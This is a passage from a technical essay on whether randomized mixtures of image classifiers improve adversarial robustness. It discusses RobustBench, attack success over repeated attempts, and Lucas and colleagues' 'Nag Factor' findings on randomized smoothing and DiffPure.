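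Bunzel's list comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that accepts only models without randomness, so randomized mixtures cannot appear there. RobustBench excludes them because randomized defenses often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. One of its entries, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with a non-robust one deterministically. It has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 listed models, at 95.2%.

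The mixtures consist of much smaller networks, so the comparison reflects differences between the networks more than the effect of mixing. A fairer test would mix two of the leading networks. By Dbouk and Shanbhag's bound for two members, mixing the best network with another could help only if the other had more than 50.6% accuracy under attack. Many networks on the leaderboard meet that condition. Whether mixing would help then depends on how often the two networks have different weaknesses on the same image, and the experiments with smaller networks suggest that this is rare.

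### Repeated attempts

All these accuracies are for a single attempt per image, which is the right measure if a failed attack harms the adversary, for example by raising an alarm. If the adversary can keep trying, an attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in five independent attempts with probability $1-(1/2)^5\approx0.97$.

If the defender draws a new classifier for every attempt, the risk over $N$ attempts is

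$$1-\mathbb E\big[(1-e(x,y))^N\big],$$

where $e(x,y)$ is again the error probability at the worst perturbation. For a deterministic classifier, $e$ is 0 or 1 and further attempts change nothing. For the mixtures in the examples, they matter a great deal:

| Attempts | Four points: even mixture | Four points: best linear classifier | Three points: even mixture | Three points: $h_1$ or $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
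| 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.333 | 0.984 | 1 |

In the four-point example, the mixture is worse than a single linear classifier when the adversary gets two attempts. With unlimited attempts, a mixture is correct only on inputs where the adversary can fool none of its members, so it cannot beat its best member. The four-network BARRE mixture, which has 52.1% accuracy against one attempt, would then have at most 48.7%, the accuracy of its first network.

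Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the "Nag Factor" and argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. They compared randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. When an attacker resubmits the same input, the fixed version always gives the same answer, but the random one eventually misclassifies many inputs. The random version was less robust for every number of noisy copies per prediction they tried, including the usual 100.

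This comparison assumes that the attacker does not tailor the input to the fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues also tested attackers who do. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote used about five noisy copies. But DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, had 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two.

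Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness is deterministic, since the fixed version keeps about three quarters of it. But one would also expect the jump from 67% to 83% from a mixture whose draw is hidden. The jump could equally have occurred because the attack failed to account for the changing noise, as happened with boosted adversarial training. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

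Drawing a classifier once and keeping it is not always a good substitute for a mixture. In the three-point example, drawing a new classifier for each attempt is better for any finite number of attempts, though only slightly better after five.

An adversary cannot defeat a mixture merely by learning its probabilities. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found this for applicants who strategically adjust their features. Mixtures of two decision trees outperformed the best single tree when the cost of adjusting was intermediate. When applicants pooled their observations, the mixtures kept this advantage, but hiding a fixed tree no longer helped. The paper gives no efficient way to train such mixtures.
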